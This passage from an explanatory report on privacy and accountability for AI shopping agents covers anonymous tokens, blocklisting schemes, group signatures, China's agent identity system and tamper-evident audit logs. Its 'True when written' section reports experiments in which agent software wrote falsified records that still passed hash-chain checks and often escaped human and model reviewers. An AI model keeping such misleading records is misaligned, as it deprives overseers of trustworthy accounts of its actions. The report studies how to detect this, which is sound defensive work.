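The shop can't compensate by giving users of stricter anchors a larger starting balance, because it doesn't know which anchor a user has. As Mozilla points out, the starting balance has to suit the weakest anchor in the set. Users can earn more access through good behaviour, but a customer who places a single order never benefits.

A shop also needs to find out which anchors vouch for abusers. Mozilla proposes that each client send an encrypted record of its anchor, split between several servers so that none can read it alone. Together, the servers would calculate how much abuse came through each anchor, and the shop could stop accepting the worst ones. This part would do the most to reconcile openness with accountability, but the MoLE draft has only a placeholder for it.

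Cloudflare cites the certificates that prove a website's identity as a precedent. Many organisations issue them under common rules, public logs record what they issue, and those that break the rules face consequences. But a handful of browser makers decide which issuers to trust, so this system is only partly decentralised. The three properties seem to be matters of degree, and a designer can trade some of one for more of another.

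### Small sets and separate keys

A valid proof hides a user only among those who could have produced the same proof. An anchor that secretly used a different key for each user could recognise each one. If the shop's 10,000 users were divided among 100 keys, for example because each business customer had its own signing key, each user would hide among only 100. A moderator could also shrink the group by showing different visitors different lists of accepted anchors, or by filling its list with invented ones. If nine of the ten anchors on a list do not exist, the moderator knows that every user's endorsement comes from the tenth.

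Short validity periods also divide users, because each period has its own endorsements. Schlesinger and colleagues list this and the invented anchors among the problems they have not yet addressed.

Their main defence against separate keys and lists is for anchors and moderators to publish their keys and lists where every client can check that it sees the same ones as everyone else. A client's maker can also hold back endorsements until enough people have them. On an agent platform, the platform makes the client, so its users would rely on it to do both.

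Tokens also don't hide network addresses, browser fingerprints or timing. Users of a shared platform are harder to single out by address or browser than people at home, since thousands of them already share both.

### Gatekeepers and growing demands

The blog rud.is accepts most of the mathematics in PACT but objects to how it distributes power. Whoever can issue tokens decides who counts as legitimate, and some of the largest companies on the web are behind the project. The blog compares PACT to Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal that would have let sites check which software a visitor was running. Google abandoned that proposal in 2023 after public criticism.

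Mozilla agrees about the danger and criticises Apple's Private Access Tokens for requiring hardware that the manufacturer controls. It replies that in PACT each site chooses its moderator and each moderator chooses its anchors, so no one has to approve a new anchor for the whole system. That prevents a formal monopoly, but small shops may well adopt whatever list their security company recommends. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that large moderators have an advantage because they see more of each client's behaviour.

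The blog also argues that optional tokens will gradually become compulsory. When few visitors have tokens, a site uses them to let people skip a CAPTCHA. Once most visitors have tokens, visitors without them look suspicious, and each site has a reason to treat those visitors a little worse. Archive crawlers, security researchers, Tor users and people with unusual browsers would suffer most, even though nobody had decided to exclude them.

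Mozilla answers that visitors without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do today. *MoLE Protocols* adds that clients should sometimes randomly decline to present a credential when a site does not require one, so that sites have to keep serving visitors without credentials. This might work if all the major browsers did it, because a shop that turned away visitors without credentials would lose customers. But it does not apply to sites that openly require a credential, and the drafts do not forbid sites from requiring one.

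Sites could also demand proof of more and more facts. Cloudflare warns that a system for proving that a user solved a CAPTCHA could later be used to prove that they have an Apple or Google account, which would exclude everyone else. It argues for building the system anyway, because sites already demand accounts and collect digital fingerprints, and users can at least see what a token request requires them to prove. Its proposed test is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser and still access the web. Cloudflare says development should stop if approval from certain hardware makers becomes the only signal that works.

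Fraud could push the system in that direction. Anyone who can obtain endorsements cheaply can sell access to them, just as resellers sell accounts. According to the blog, issuers will probably respond by tying tokens to approved hardware, which is harder to fake than an email address. The card tester would then have to buy 30 phones instead of 30 logins, and an honest customer without an approved phone might not be able to pay.

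## Tokens that allow a user to be blocked or identified afterwards

Anonymous tokens limit what each user can do, but they give the shop little power over someone it has already served. Fraud is often discovered long after the sale. A bank declines a bad card within seconds, but if a stolen card works, the shop may not find out until the owner disputes the payment weeks later.

By then the tester has left, and the shop has only an old token. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "asynchronous negative feedback problem". The person who should receive the penalty is anonymous, may be offline, and has an incentive to avoid it. Some designs let the shop block the person behind an old token without learning who they are, while others let an authority recover the person's name.

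### Nymble

Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2011), in *Nymble*, wanted sites such as Wikipedia to be able to block one Tor user instead of all of them. Their system divides the work between two organisations, a pseudonym manager and a nymble manager:

1. Once a day, the user contacts the pseudonym manager without Tor and shows control of something that is hard to get in large numbers. Nymble used an IP address, but an account on an agent platform would also work. The manager returns a pseudonym for the day.
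2. The user contacts the nymble manager through Tor, presents the pseudonym and names a site. The manager returns 288 tickets for that site, one for every five minutes of the day.
3. To connect, the user shows the site the ticket for the current five minutes. The site accepts each ticket once.
4. If the site later discovers abuse, it sends the ticket to the nymble manager. In return it gets a seed, from which it can calculate all of that user's tickets for the rest of the day and refuse them.

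The complaint affects only later tickets because of how the manager makes them. Each period has a secret seed, and two hash functions, f and g, produce the next seed and the number on the ticket:

seedₜ₊₁ = f(seedₜ)  ticketₜ = g(seedₜ)

If the shop complains at 15:00 about a visit at 14:00, it can recognise the user's tickets from 15:00 onwards. Every earlier visit stays unlinkable because nobody can run a hash function backwards. A site can therefore block people for any reason, even a bad one, without learning what else they did. If it complains about two visits by the same person, the manager answers the second complaint with a random seed, so the site does not learn that the visits were connected.

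Blocked users also need protection, since a site that holds the seed could link their later visits that day. Before showing a ticket, the user's software downloads the site's blocklist, which the nymble manager has signed, and disconnects if the user is on it.

Nymble is fast because it uses only simple cryptography. On a laptop of the time, the nymble manager made a day's tickets in 9 milliseconds, and a site checked a ticket against a list of 500 blocked users in less than a millisecond. Setting up a connection over the internet from scratch took about two seconds.

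Nymble requires trust in its two managers. The pseudonym manager can link users to pseudonyms, and the nymble manager can link pseudonyms to the sites they visit, so together they could work out which sites each user visits. Either one could also readmit a blocked user, or get an innocent user blocked by giving that user's pseudonym or tickets to someone else. An agent platform would be the natural pseudonym manager, but its own machines visit the shop, so it could link users to their visits by itself unless it deleted its session records. Nymble would then hide users only from the shop.

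Suppose the card tester tries ten cards a minute and the shop closes the session after ten declined payments. The tester can't open another session in the same five minutes because the ticket for that period is already used, and the shop files its complaint before the next period begins. The tester gets ten attempts that day instead of 600. Trying all 600 cards would take 60 accounts, which is profitable only if each account costs less than $10.

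The tester can start again the next day. Nymble lifts all blocks at the end of each day, partly because IP addresses pass to new users. It accepts complaints only about the same day's visits, so it would not help with a payment that the card's owner disputes three weeks later.

### Blocking without a trusted manager

In *BLAC*, Tsang, Au and colleagues (2010) objected to any third party that can link or name users at will, because users can never be sure that it will keep its word or judge them fairly. Their system still needs someone to enrol users and give each only one credential, but the enroller cannot recognise them afterwards.

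The credential contains a secret number, x, that only the user's software knows. For each visit, the software picks a random serial number s and calculates a tag:

t = H(s ‖ site)ˣ

H is a hash function, and nobody can feasibly work out x from t, just as in Schnorr's proof. The shop stores s and t, and if it later objects to the visit, it adds both to its blocklist. Every user who visits after that must prove in zero knowledge that none of the tags on the list comes from their own x.

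A small example shows why this works. Each result is the remainder after division by 23, and the hash of a listed visit is 4. The card tester's secret is 3, so the tag on the list is the remainder of 4³ = 64, which is 18. An honest customer whose secret is 5 would get the remainder of 4⁵ = 1,024, which is 12. The customer can prove that their result differs from 18 without revealing the 12 or the 5. The tester can't, because their result is 18.

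The shop can also allow several strikes before it refuses a customer. Honest customers mistype card numbers, so the shop might list a tag for every declined payment and refuse only customers with five or more tags on the list. Each customer then proves that fewer than five of the listed tags are theirs. The shop can forgive a customer by deleting a tag, without knowing whose it is.

The difficulty is the amount of computation, because every user has to prove something about every entry. With 1,000 entries, the shop's 6,000 customers would together make six million comparisons an hour. The Nymble paper, which shares several authors with BLAC, describes Nymble as several orders of magnitude faster.

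Later designs reduced the work. In PEREA, for example, users prove only that their most recent tickets are not on the list. According to Shih and colleagues, the number of tickets checked must be the same for every user. If it is small, the ticket from a busy user's offence could stop being one of their most recent before anyone has judged the offence, so the site must either strictly limit visits or suspend the service while its moderators catch up.

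Rosenberg, Maller and Miers (2021), in *SNARKBlock*, reduced the work required of servers, which in earlier schemes grew in proportion to the blocklist. With SNARKBlock it grows only logarithmically, so doubling the list adds a small fixed amount. *ShadowBlock* (2025), which proposes a rival scheme, points out that removing a single entry from a SNARKBlock list forces all the remaining users to redo their proofs. Unblocking someone therefore takes much more work than in BLAC, where it takes the site no extra work.

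### Penalties that the user's own software applies

In zk-promises, nobody has to search a list of other people's offences. The user's software keeps a record of the user's standing, such as a reputation score and whether a site has banned them. A public bulletin board stores a commitment to each record, which is a scrambled value that fixes the contents without revealing them. At the shop, it would work like this:

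1. At checkout, the client proves that its record allows the payment. It gives the shop a random-looking ticket and adds the same ticket to its own list of open ones. It also reveals the old record's nullifier, so it cannot return to an earlier version.
2. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the shop posts the ticket on the bulletin board with an encrypted instruction, such as a ban or the loss of three points.
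3. The client looks up its open tickets on the board. If one has appeared, the client must carry out the instruction and prove that it did.
4. At the next checkout, the client also proves that it has finished such a check recently, for example in the past 24 hours.

The tester can refuse to look at the board, but then cannot pay. The shop never learns whose record its instruction changed.

Shih and colleagues measured how long the computations took on a desktop computer. The server took about 3 milliseconds to check a proof and handled 268 requests a second. The client took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds to prove that it was in good standing, and up to a second to check one open ticket. They judged this practical for English Wikipedia, where editors make 90% of their reversals within five hours of the original edit, so tickets could expire after a day.

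On an agent platform, the platform's servers would do the client's work. If each of the 6,000 customers had one open ticket, checking it and proving good standing would take about 0.83 seconds per order. The hour's orders would take 83 minutes of computing, which two desktop computers could handle.

A tester who checked the board just before the shop posted a ban could carry on for almost a day before the ban took effect. Only a separate limit on attempts would prevent hundreds more in that time. The shop can shorten the delay by requiring a more recent check.

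Handling card fraud also requires tickets to stay open for months, because disputes arrive late. A customer with a handful of orders could easily check all their open tickets, but the list of those tickets records what the customer did. Shih and colleagues warn that anyone who seizes the user's device or subpoenas its contents could use the list to identify the user's actions, and they consider this risk unavoidable. With a cloud agent, the list is on a computer that belongs to the platform, so a court could order the platform to hand over every user's list.

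The example in their paper gives users with low scores one edit a day and users with better scores ten, so that new accounts are less useful to banned users. If the shop limited payments in the same way, a new account would be worth about $1 a day to the tester, less than the $2 price of a stolen login. But stolen accounts with a good history would become more valuable, because the thief would inherit the score.

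zk-promises is still a research prototype. The page for its software, *Artifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), warns that the code is full of security vulnerabilities and that nobody should use it to protect real communications.

### Group signatures

A block does not return the shop's money or give the police a suspect. Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, keep each signer anonymous to the public but allow an official, the opener, to find out who signed. They have four operations:

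- **Join.** The user's software chooses a secret, and an issuer certifies it without seeing it. The issuer also records the user's name beside a number that belongs to the certificate.
- **Sign.** The software encrypts that number so that only the opener can read it. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid certificate and that the encrypted number is the right one.
- **Verify.** Anyone can check the proof with a single public key for the whole group. The shop learns that one of the platform's users signed, but not which.
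- **Open.** The opener decrypts the number and looks up the name.

The encryption uses fresh random numbers for each signature, so two signatures by the same user look unrelated. If the tester signed all 600 payment attempts, the shop could not tell whether the signatures came from one person or 600, but the opener could trace each signature to the tester.

People may go to prison because of an opening, so it must be impossible to frame an innocent member. Officials pose a greater danger than other users. A corrupt issuer could try to create a second certificate in someone's name, and a corrupt opener could lie about the decrypted number. Well-designed schemes prevent both. Creating a signature that opens to a user requires a secret that the user's software chose and the issuer never saw, and the opener must publish a proof that the decryption is correct. Even if the issuer and opener work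 together, they cannot produce convincing evidence against someone who did not sign.

This guarantee disappears if someone else holds the user's secret. A thief who copies it can sign as the user, and the opening will be technically correct even though it names the wrong person. An agent platform that stores the secrets of a million users could sign as any of them. To preserve the guarantee, a user would have to keep the secret on their own phone and approve each payment there, which removes some of the convenience of having an agent.

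Group signatures are also awkward for blocking. In the Nymble paper, Tsang and colleagues review the options. With a basic scheme, the shop would have to ask the group's manager about every visitor. With a variant called traceable signatures, the manager can publish a value that exposes all of one member's signatures, including innocent ones from before the offence. Another variant lets the shop check signatures against its own blocklist, but with 1,000 entries, each check would have taken tens of seconds on the computers of the time.

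### Naming someone without an opener

Some schemes need no opener, because a user who breaks the rule reveals their own identity. The classic example is electronic cash, where the offence is spending the same coin twice. It uses the same mathematics as Schnorr's proof, in which the user answers a challenge c with s = k + cx. The coin fixes k in advance, and x identifies the owner.

Suppose k is 5 and x is 7. The first shop sends the challenge 2 and receives 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The shop cannot work out x from this, because many pairs of k and x give 19. If the owner spends the coin again and the second shop sends the challenge 3, the answer is 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the challenges gives (26 − 19) / (3 − 2) = 7, which is x and identifies the owner.

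A shop could use this to limit each user to five payment attempts a day and identify anyone who makes a sixth. The card tester would stop at five, but an honest customer whose agent crashed and repeated a payment might be exposed. As Tsang and colleagues point out in the BLAC paper, such schemes work only for offences that a program can count, and entering a stolen card number is not one of them.

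### Sharing the opening key

A single opener could identify any user at any time, and so could anyone who stole its key. The usual remedy is to divide the key among custodians so that several must take part in every opening. Each does part of the decryption without ever reassembling the key, and only the combined result reveals the number.

In a small example, again using remainders after division by 23, the opening key is 10. One custodian holds 3 and the other holds 7, which add up to 10. The public key is 12, the remainder when 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is divided by 23.

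1. The user's number is 6. The software picks a random number, 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 and 6 × 12⁴, which leaves 9. The signature contains the 16 and the 9.
2. The first custodian raises 16 to the power of 3 and gets 2.
3. The second custodian raises 16 to the power of 7 and gets 18.
4. Multiplying the two results gives 36, which leaves 13. The number that gives 9 when multiplied by 13 is 6, because 6 × 13 = 78 leaves 9.

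Neither custodian's result reveals the 6. But if either custodian loses a share or refuses to cooperate, no opening is possible. Threshold schemes avoid this by letting any k of n custodians perform the opening. To require two, designers hide the key in the equation of a straight line and give each custodian one point on it. Any two custodians can then work out the line and recover the key, but one alone learns nothing about the key. Curves of higher degree allow larger thresholds.

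Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining any given custodian's share, each custodian has a 5% chance of being unavailable when police make a proper request, and custodians fail independently.

| Who has to take part | An attacker can open signatures | A proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One opener | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |

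Whether the custodians are independent matters more than the choice of threshold. Five custodians who run the same software are exposed to the same bugs, and five government offices in one country may all obey the same order.

### Certificates for connected vehicles

Engineers have already specified a large system of this kind for cars. Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed several times a second so that others nearby can brake in time. Receivers need each message to be signed, because a false one could cause a crash, but a permanent signing key would let anyone with a few roadside radios track a car. Cars of the same model carry the same radio and software, so except for what they report, they are as hard to tell apart as sessions on a shared platform.

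In the American design, the Security Credential Management System, a car typically has 20 certificates valid for one week and switches between them every few minutes. The certificates contain no name or number plate. Several organisations share the work of issuing them. A registration authority knows which car is requesting certificates but cannot read the finished ones. A certificate authority signs them without knowing which car they are for. Two linkage authorities each supply half of a hidden number that goes into every certificate.

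If a car sends false messages, an investigating authority asks the certificate authority which request led to the certificate, and the registration authority then stops supplying that car. The linkage authorities each release a seed, which the investigators publish. Other cars can use the seeds to calculate the numbers in the offender's remaining certificates and ignore its messages. The seeds form a one-way chain, as in Nymble, so the car's earlier journeys stay unlinked. Finding the owner takes a further step, because the registration authority knows the device but not who drives it. The European design also separates the authority that knows the vehicle from the one that issues its short-lived certificates.

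Pilot projects in New York City, Tampa and Wyoming have used the American system. It shows that separate organisations can block one of many near-identical devices even though no organisation can track that device alone.

Switching certificates gives drivers modest privacy. A car that drives ten hours a week and switches every five minutes uses each of its 20 certificates about six times, so an observer who records the whole week can link the trips on which the same certificate appears. An observer can also recognize a car that switches certificates on an empty road. Blocking works better for cars than it would for agents, because the offender has to replace hardware, while the card tester needs only another $2 login.

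### China's two-agency design

China has built a national identity system for AI agents that divides knowledge between two government bodies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an alternative to the common industry rule that every agent must be identifiable.

A person first proves their identity once, with a facial check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The service passes a reference number, but not the name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under the state planning agency. The person then registers each agent's public key with the center, which issues a credential stating that a verified person stands behind the agent. The agent uses the credential to produce a new proof for each call to a service that requires one.

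The ministry can therefore match reference numbers to people, and the center can match reference numbers to agents. To trace an agent, a legal authority compels the center to hand over the agent's reference number, then compels the ministry to identify the person that number belongs to. A thief who broke into only one of the databases would not find a list of people and their agents.

He and colleagues call the separation "institutional rather than cryptographic" and acknowledge that no technical control stops an improper request. A state that can compel both agencies can identify any or all users. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can combine the two logs to review whole cases, because whoever did so would hold both halves. The system does not notify people when an authority has identified them. He and colleagues concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better, but they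 did not use one because the police ministry's existing service separated the agencies this way, and because the state would probably appoint the custodians anyway.

The authors have a stake in the system. One is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped to develop it and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The others work for the institutions that run the system or for the national register of organisations. Outsiders cannot inspect or reproduce the system, so the paper is almost the only evidence of how it works.

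The paper dates from July 2026, before the launch, and contains no usage figures. It gives the launch date as the third quarter of 2026, which has now passed, but it is unconfirmed whether the system opened to the public on time. Registration is voluntary under current law, though any service may refuse agents that lack the credential.

The design also offers less anonymity towards websites than Nymble or BLAC does. Each agent has a permanent public address, so two shops can compare their records and track it. Blocking is harder too. A shop can refuse one agent, but the owner can register another without a new identity check, and the shop cannot tell that both belong to the same person. The center could cut off all of someone's agents at once, but it acts only on formal requests from government agencies. The design assumes that agents run on their owners' own machines or private cloud. On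 a shared platform, the platform's account records would be a much more direct way to identify an agent's owner.

### The card tester under each design

The designs differ most in what happens during the hour of the attack and in who can find out the tester's name afterwards.

| Design | What happens to the tester | Who can learn the name | Whom users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nymble | Loses access to the shop for the rest of the day | Nobody, unless both managers pool their records | Two managers |
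| BLAC | Loses access until the shop removes the entries | Nobody | The enroller, but only to give each person one credential |
| zk-promises | Loses access when the next check of the board is due | Nobody, unless someone obtains the client's records | The enroller, and whoever runs the bulletin board, to show everyone the same one |
| Group signature, one opener | Can finish all 600 attempts | The opener | The opener |
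| Group signature, shared key | Can finish all 600 attempts | Enough custodians together | Enough custodians to refuse improper requests |
| China's system | Loses access with one agent, but can register another | An authority that compels both agencies | The state |

A group signature identifies the tester only after the damage is done, so a shop that used one would still need to limit attempts. But the risk of being identified would deter testers. A 2% chance of conviction outweighs the cards' value to the tester, so this deterrent would work even if opening the signature led to a stolen account, a paid stand-in or a failed prosecution 49 times out of 50.

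But those 49 openings would expose other people, including victims of account theft, to a police inquiry. He and his colleagues expect a black market in verified identities to appear around their system too, because one face check is enough to register any number of agents.

The shop could let people browse with tokens that nobody can open and ask for a group signature only at checkout. An opener would then be unable to trace the 3,999 users who never pay, and the 6,000 who order give the shop a name and address anyway.

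### The dispute over built-in tracing

Computer scientists have argued about built-in tracing since the 1990s, when governments first proposed to keep copies of encryption keys. Hal Abelson and colleagues argued against such access in reports published in 1997 and 2015. The reports dealt with the content of messages, whereas an opening key reveals only who sent something. Nevertheless, He and colleagues accept that the objections also apply to identity, and they reply to three of them.

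One objection is that a tracing system gives attackers a single valuable target. In 2004 and 2005, for example, intruders used the wiretapping function built into Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. He et al. answer that their system has no single database to steal and that half of a record is useless without the other half.

That reply is only partly convincing. As they acknowledge elsewhere, the center's records connect all of a person's agents, and an agent that books one household's appointments reveals its owner through what it does. Someone who stole the center's half and obtained a few services' logs could identify some people without the ministry's half.

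Another objection is that tracing makes a system more complicated and therefore less secure. He et al. claim only to have reduced this problem, by relying on separate institutions instead of new cryptography. The problem would be worse with a threshold scheme, since someone has to create, replace and recover the shares for decades.

They do not claim to answer the objection that a tracing system, once it exists, becomes normal and its uses multiply. An authority that begins with serious crime may move on to minor offences, civil disputes and routine surveillance. They recommend an independent oversight body, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and published statistics on how often authorities trace someone. All of these safeguards depend on the government they are supposed to restrain. Group signatures raise a further problem, because an opener can name the signer of a years-old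 message for as long as the key exists. Custodians can reduce this danger by starting a new key every month and destroying the old one, but police must then request a trace before the key is destroyed.

The best argument for tracing is that some victims need an identifiable defendant. He and colleagues write that a system in which nobody can ever trace an agent provides "immunity" rather than accountability. This is true of compensation and prosecution, but a service can block or limit users without knowing their names. In the BLAC paper, Tsang and colleagues argue that exposing a user's identity is too harsh a punishment for most misconduct, such as defacing a web page. Both arguments can be right about different offences, which is a reason to build openable tokens only for actions that can cause serious loss.

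Whether to build these tokens depends on whom users have most reason to fear. He and colleagues say identity escrow (their term for keeping names in reserve for the authorities) makes sense where companies are the main threat and courts effectively control the police. Where courts do not control the police, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to say which description fits China.

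An international agent platform has users in both kinds of country. Unlike a national system, it could place three custodians in three countries and require any two of them to act together to identify a user. No government could then identify a user by ordering only its own country's custodian to act. Police would have to persuade a second country's custodian, and probably its courts, that the request was justified. That could take months, so it would suit a fraud prosecution better than an emergency.

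## What audit logs should record, how long to keep them and who may read them

Opening a signature gives the police a name, but they need a log to find out what that person's agent did. The platform also needs a log to find which account made the 600 card attempts the shop reports. However, a log detailed enough to identify the card tester also shows what the other 9,999 users were doing.

### The fields that connect an action to a user

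*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the minimum contents of an agent's audit records. The records must identify the agent, the user it acts for, the tool or site it uses, the action it requests and whether the system allowed that action. They must also include the time and a correlation identifier, a reference number that travels with a request so that different parties can match their records of it. Any risk assessment that influenced the decision must be recorded too, as must any later withdrawal of permission and its cause. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft.

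Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this list includes the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. For the shop, those details are the card number and the amount. A fuller record of one card attempt might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:20:07 UTC | Matches the shop's record of the attempt |
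| Session | s-58213 | Groups everything the agent did in one run |
| User | Pseudonym p-9382 | Leads to the account |
| Chain of delegation | p-9382 → shopping agent → checkout agent | Shows who passed the task to whom |
| Tool call | Submit payment form | Separates paying from browsing |
| Destination | The shop's checkout page | Separates this shop from other sites |
| Digest of the content | b71e… | Picks out this attempt among others at the same moment |

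The digest is a hash of the request, so the shop can hash the request it received and send the result to the platform, which looks for the same value in its log. The IETF's *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), another draft, proposes a signed record that commits to the exact bytes of a request before the agent sends it, and a second record with a digest of what the agent actually sent.

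A thief could recover a card number from a hash of the number alone by guessing, just as they could recover an email address from a plain hash. The first six digits identify the bank and the last is a check digit, which leaves only a billion numbers to try and takes about 17 minutes. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents both attacks.

Suppose the platform runs all its agents under one service account, and so logs everything except the session and the user. Its record of the attempt at 14:20:07 is otherwise exact, but it could belong to any of the 10,000 users who had a session on the shop's site that hour. Losing the digest does less damage if the clocks are accurate, because the shop receives 6,600 payment attempts an hour, or about 1.8 a second, so the time alone leaves few possible matches.

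| What the log lacks | Candidates for one card attempt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The digest, with both clocks accurate to the second | About 3 |
| The digest, with clocks up to five seconds apart | About 20 |
| The digest, with times recorded only to the hour | 6,001 |
| The session and the user | 10,000 |

The chain of delegation can also break. In China's identity system, agents that a parent agent starts can share its signing key, so a signature identifies only the group, not the agent that acted. He and colleagues list this as a limitation. Another IETF draft observes that existing audit systems often capture isolated events, and argues that auditing an agent means connecting the user's intent, the delegation, the permission and the action.

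A gap in the records is also easy to mistake for guilt. Zhao imagines a firm whose agent may email attachments to outsiders only if a person has approved the recipient and the file. The agent's record of one email has no correlation identifier, and the firm has lost that hour's approval log in a storage migration. Zhao classes the email as "undecidable" because someone may have approved it even though the records show no approval. By the same reasoning, a gap in a user's log at 14:20 does not show that the user is the card tester, even if nothing clears them.

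### Recording per session, per call or per message

He et al. use the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a record tied to an agent's identity. A designer can record nothing, or make one entry for each session, each call to a service, or each message within a session. Each increase in detail makes more actions traceable and links more of an agent's behaviour together.

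Suppose sessions on the shop's site last six minutes on average and involve 20 tool calls each. A log with one entry per session, listing start and end times and the sites visited, has 10,000 entries for the hour. About 1,000 sessions are open at any moment, so a single card attempt could have come from any of about 1,000 sessions. The platform could narrow this down without storing any content by adding a count of payment attempts to each entry. The tester's entry would show 600 attempts, and everyone else's would show 0 or 1. If the tester opened a new session for each card, the platform would have to add up the counts for each account to see the pattern.

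A log with one entry per call has about 200,000 entries and lets a reader trace an attempt to a single session. It also lists the pages each person's agent opened, which for some users include pages about HIV tests or divorce lawyers. China's system works call by call for services that require accountability. According to He and colleagues, one advantage is that withdrawing an agent's credential takes effect at its next call.

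Recording every message adds the user's instructions and the text the agent read, which can matter a good deal for assigning blame. South notes that clicking a button is a clear and auditable sign of what a user wanted, but an agent has to interpret a loose request, a photo or a forwarded email. Only the messages can show whether the instruction to test cards came from the user or was hidden on a web page. They are also the most revealing part of the log, since they may describe the illness or the divorce itself.

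The platform can log different actions at different levels of detail. It could log browsing per session and payments per call, for example. The 3,999 users who never pay would then each have a single line in the log.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A log is poor evidence if the platform could have edited it after the shop complained. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces methods for detecting such edits to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Haber and Stornetta linked entries in a hash chain, where each hash depends on its own entry and the previous hash.

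In a toy example of the effect, three sessions made 1, 600 and 1 payment attempts. The chain starts at 1. For each entry, the platform multiplies the chain's previous value by 5, adds the entry and keeps the remainder after division by 97.

1. 5 × 1 + 1 = 6.
2. 5 × 6 + 600 = 630, which leaves 48.
3. 5 × 48 + 1 = 241, which leaves 47.

If someone later changes the 600 to a 1, the second value becomes 31 and the last becomes 59 instead of 47. Anyone who wrote down the 47 can tell that the log has changed. A second change that restores the 47 would be easy to find with this toy rule, but finding one is infeasible with a real hash function.

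Someone outside the platform has to hold a copy of the latest value in the log's hash chain. If the platform holds the only copy, it can edit an entry and recalculate the whole chain without detection. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, which by themselves do not remove the need to trust whoever runs them. A platform could send the latest value to an outside time-stamping service every hour, or publish it.

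To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to go through all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. Suppose four sessions made 1, 600, 1 and 2 attempts, and the rule for combining two values is to multiply the first by 5, add the second and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Dividing 600 by 97 leaves 18, so the first pair gives 5 × 1 + 18 = 23. The second pair gives 5 × 1 + 2 = 7. Combining these results gives 5 × 23 + 7 = 122, which leaves a root of 25.

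To prove that the 600 is in the log, the platform reveals it along with the neighbouring entry's value, 1, and the second pair's value, 7. The auditor repeats the calculation and gets 25. In a real tree, the platform mixes a random number into each entry before hashing it, so the auditor can't learn anything about the neighbouring entry from its value.

A proof for a log of 10,000 entries needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. With it, the police could confirm that the tester's entry is the one the platform committed to before the complaint, without seeing anyone else's entries. A similar proof shows that today's log only adds to yesterday's. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

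### True when written

None of this shows that an entry was true in the first place. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and made its software write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out the language model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

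Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from 19 of 28 records in one set of runs, though each record looked complete.

Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered records in a study by Dai and colleagues. They changed one item in each of 115 records and asked people and language models to spot the changes. For 37% of the altered records, at least two of three human readers flagged the record. Two of the three models each flagged 49% of the altered records, and the third flagged 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones.

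A record kept by a second party can reveal alterations to an agent's log. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between the agent software and the model from outside, then compared this log with the software's own record, checking each against the other. On one set of runs, for which they had fixed the rules in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

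For payments, the shop is already the second party. It counted 6,600 attempts from the platform that hour. If the platform's log contains 6,590, ten are missing, and if it contains an attempt that the shop never received, either somebody invented it or it failed on the way. The model provider's log can serve the same purpose, but only if the provider is a separate company. Zhao proves that no signature or hash chain can establish that a log is complete for activity that no second party records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for sealing agents' records, states that it does not attempt completeness.

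A second log is also a second place data can leak from. Zhao recommends that it contain only the fields needed to settle the question and have its own limits on access and retention. The shop and the platform need only times and digests to check the payment count.

### Limiting who can read the log

The simplest protection is to store users' identities separately from their activity. The platform can write its log under pseudonyms that change every day and have a separate team hold the key that links them to accounts. A thief who copies the log then sees pseudonyms instead of customers' names. But when both teams work for the same company, a manager can order them to cooperate. China's split between two agencies has the same weakness on a larger scale. Delivery addresses and other content in the log can also identify people.

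Encrypting the content of each entry under its own key reduces that risk. *Agent Flight Recorder* does this and can disclose one event at a time. If the platform also divides the keys among three custodians and requires two of them to agree, those two can decrypt the tester's 600 payment entries without decrypting the rest of the log.

Separate keys also solve a conflict between deletion and tamper-evidence. Removing an old entry from a hash chain would make the chain fail verification. If the chain covers only the encrypted entries, the platform can instead destroy an entry's key, which makes the entry unreadable without affecting verification.

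Companies can also log every time somebody reads the data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default no employee can read the business conversations Anthropic retains under that policy. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter or suppress.

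Zhao advises buyers who hear a log called "tamper-proof" to ask for a record that the party under scrutiny did not write. The advice is about agents, but it applies equally to logs of employees' access. Anthropic partly meets it by offering eligible organisations their own access logs and control over the encryption keys, but the people whose data passes through a business customer's agent get neither.

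### How long providers keep data

The two providers' documentation gives similar default periods for business use:

| Service | Default retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
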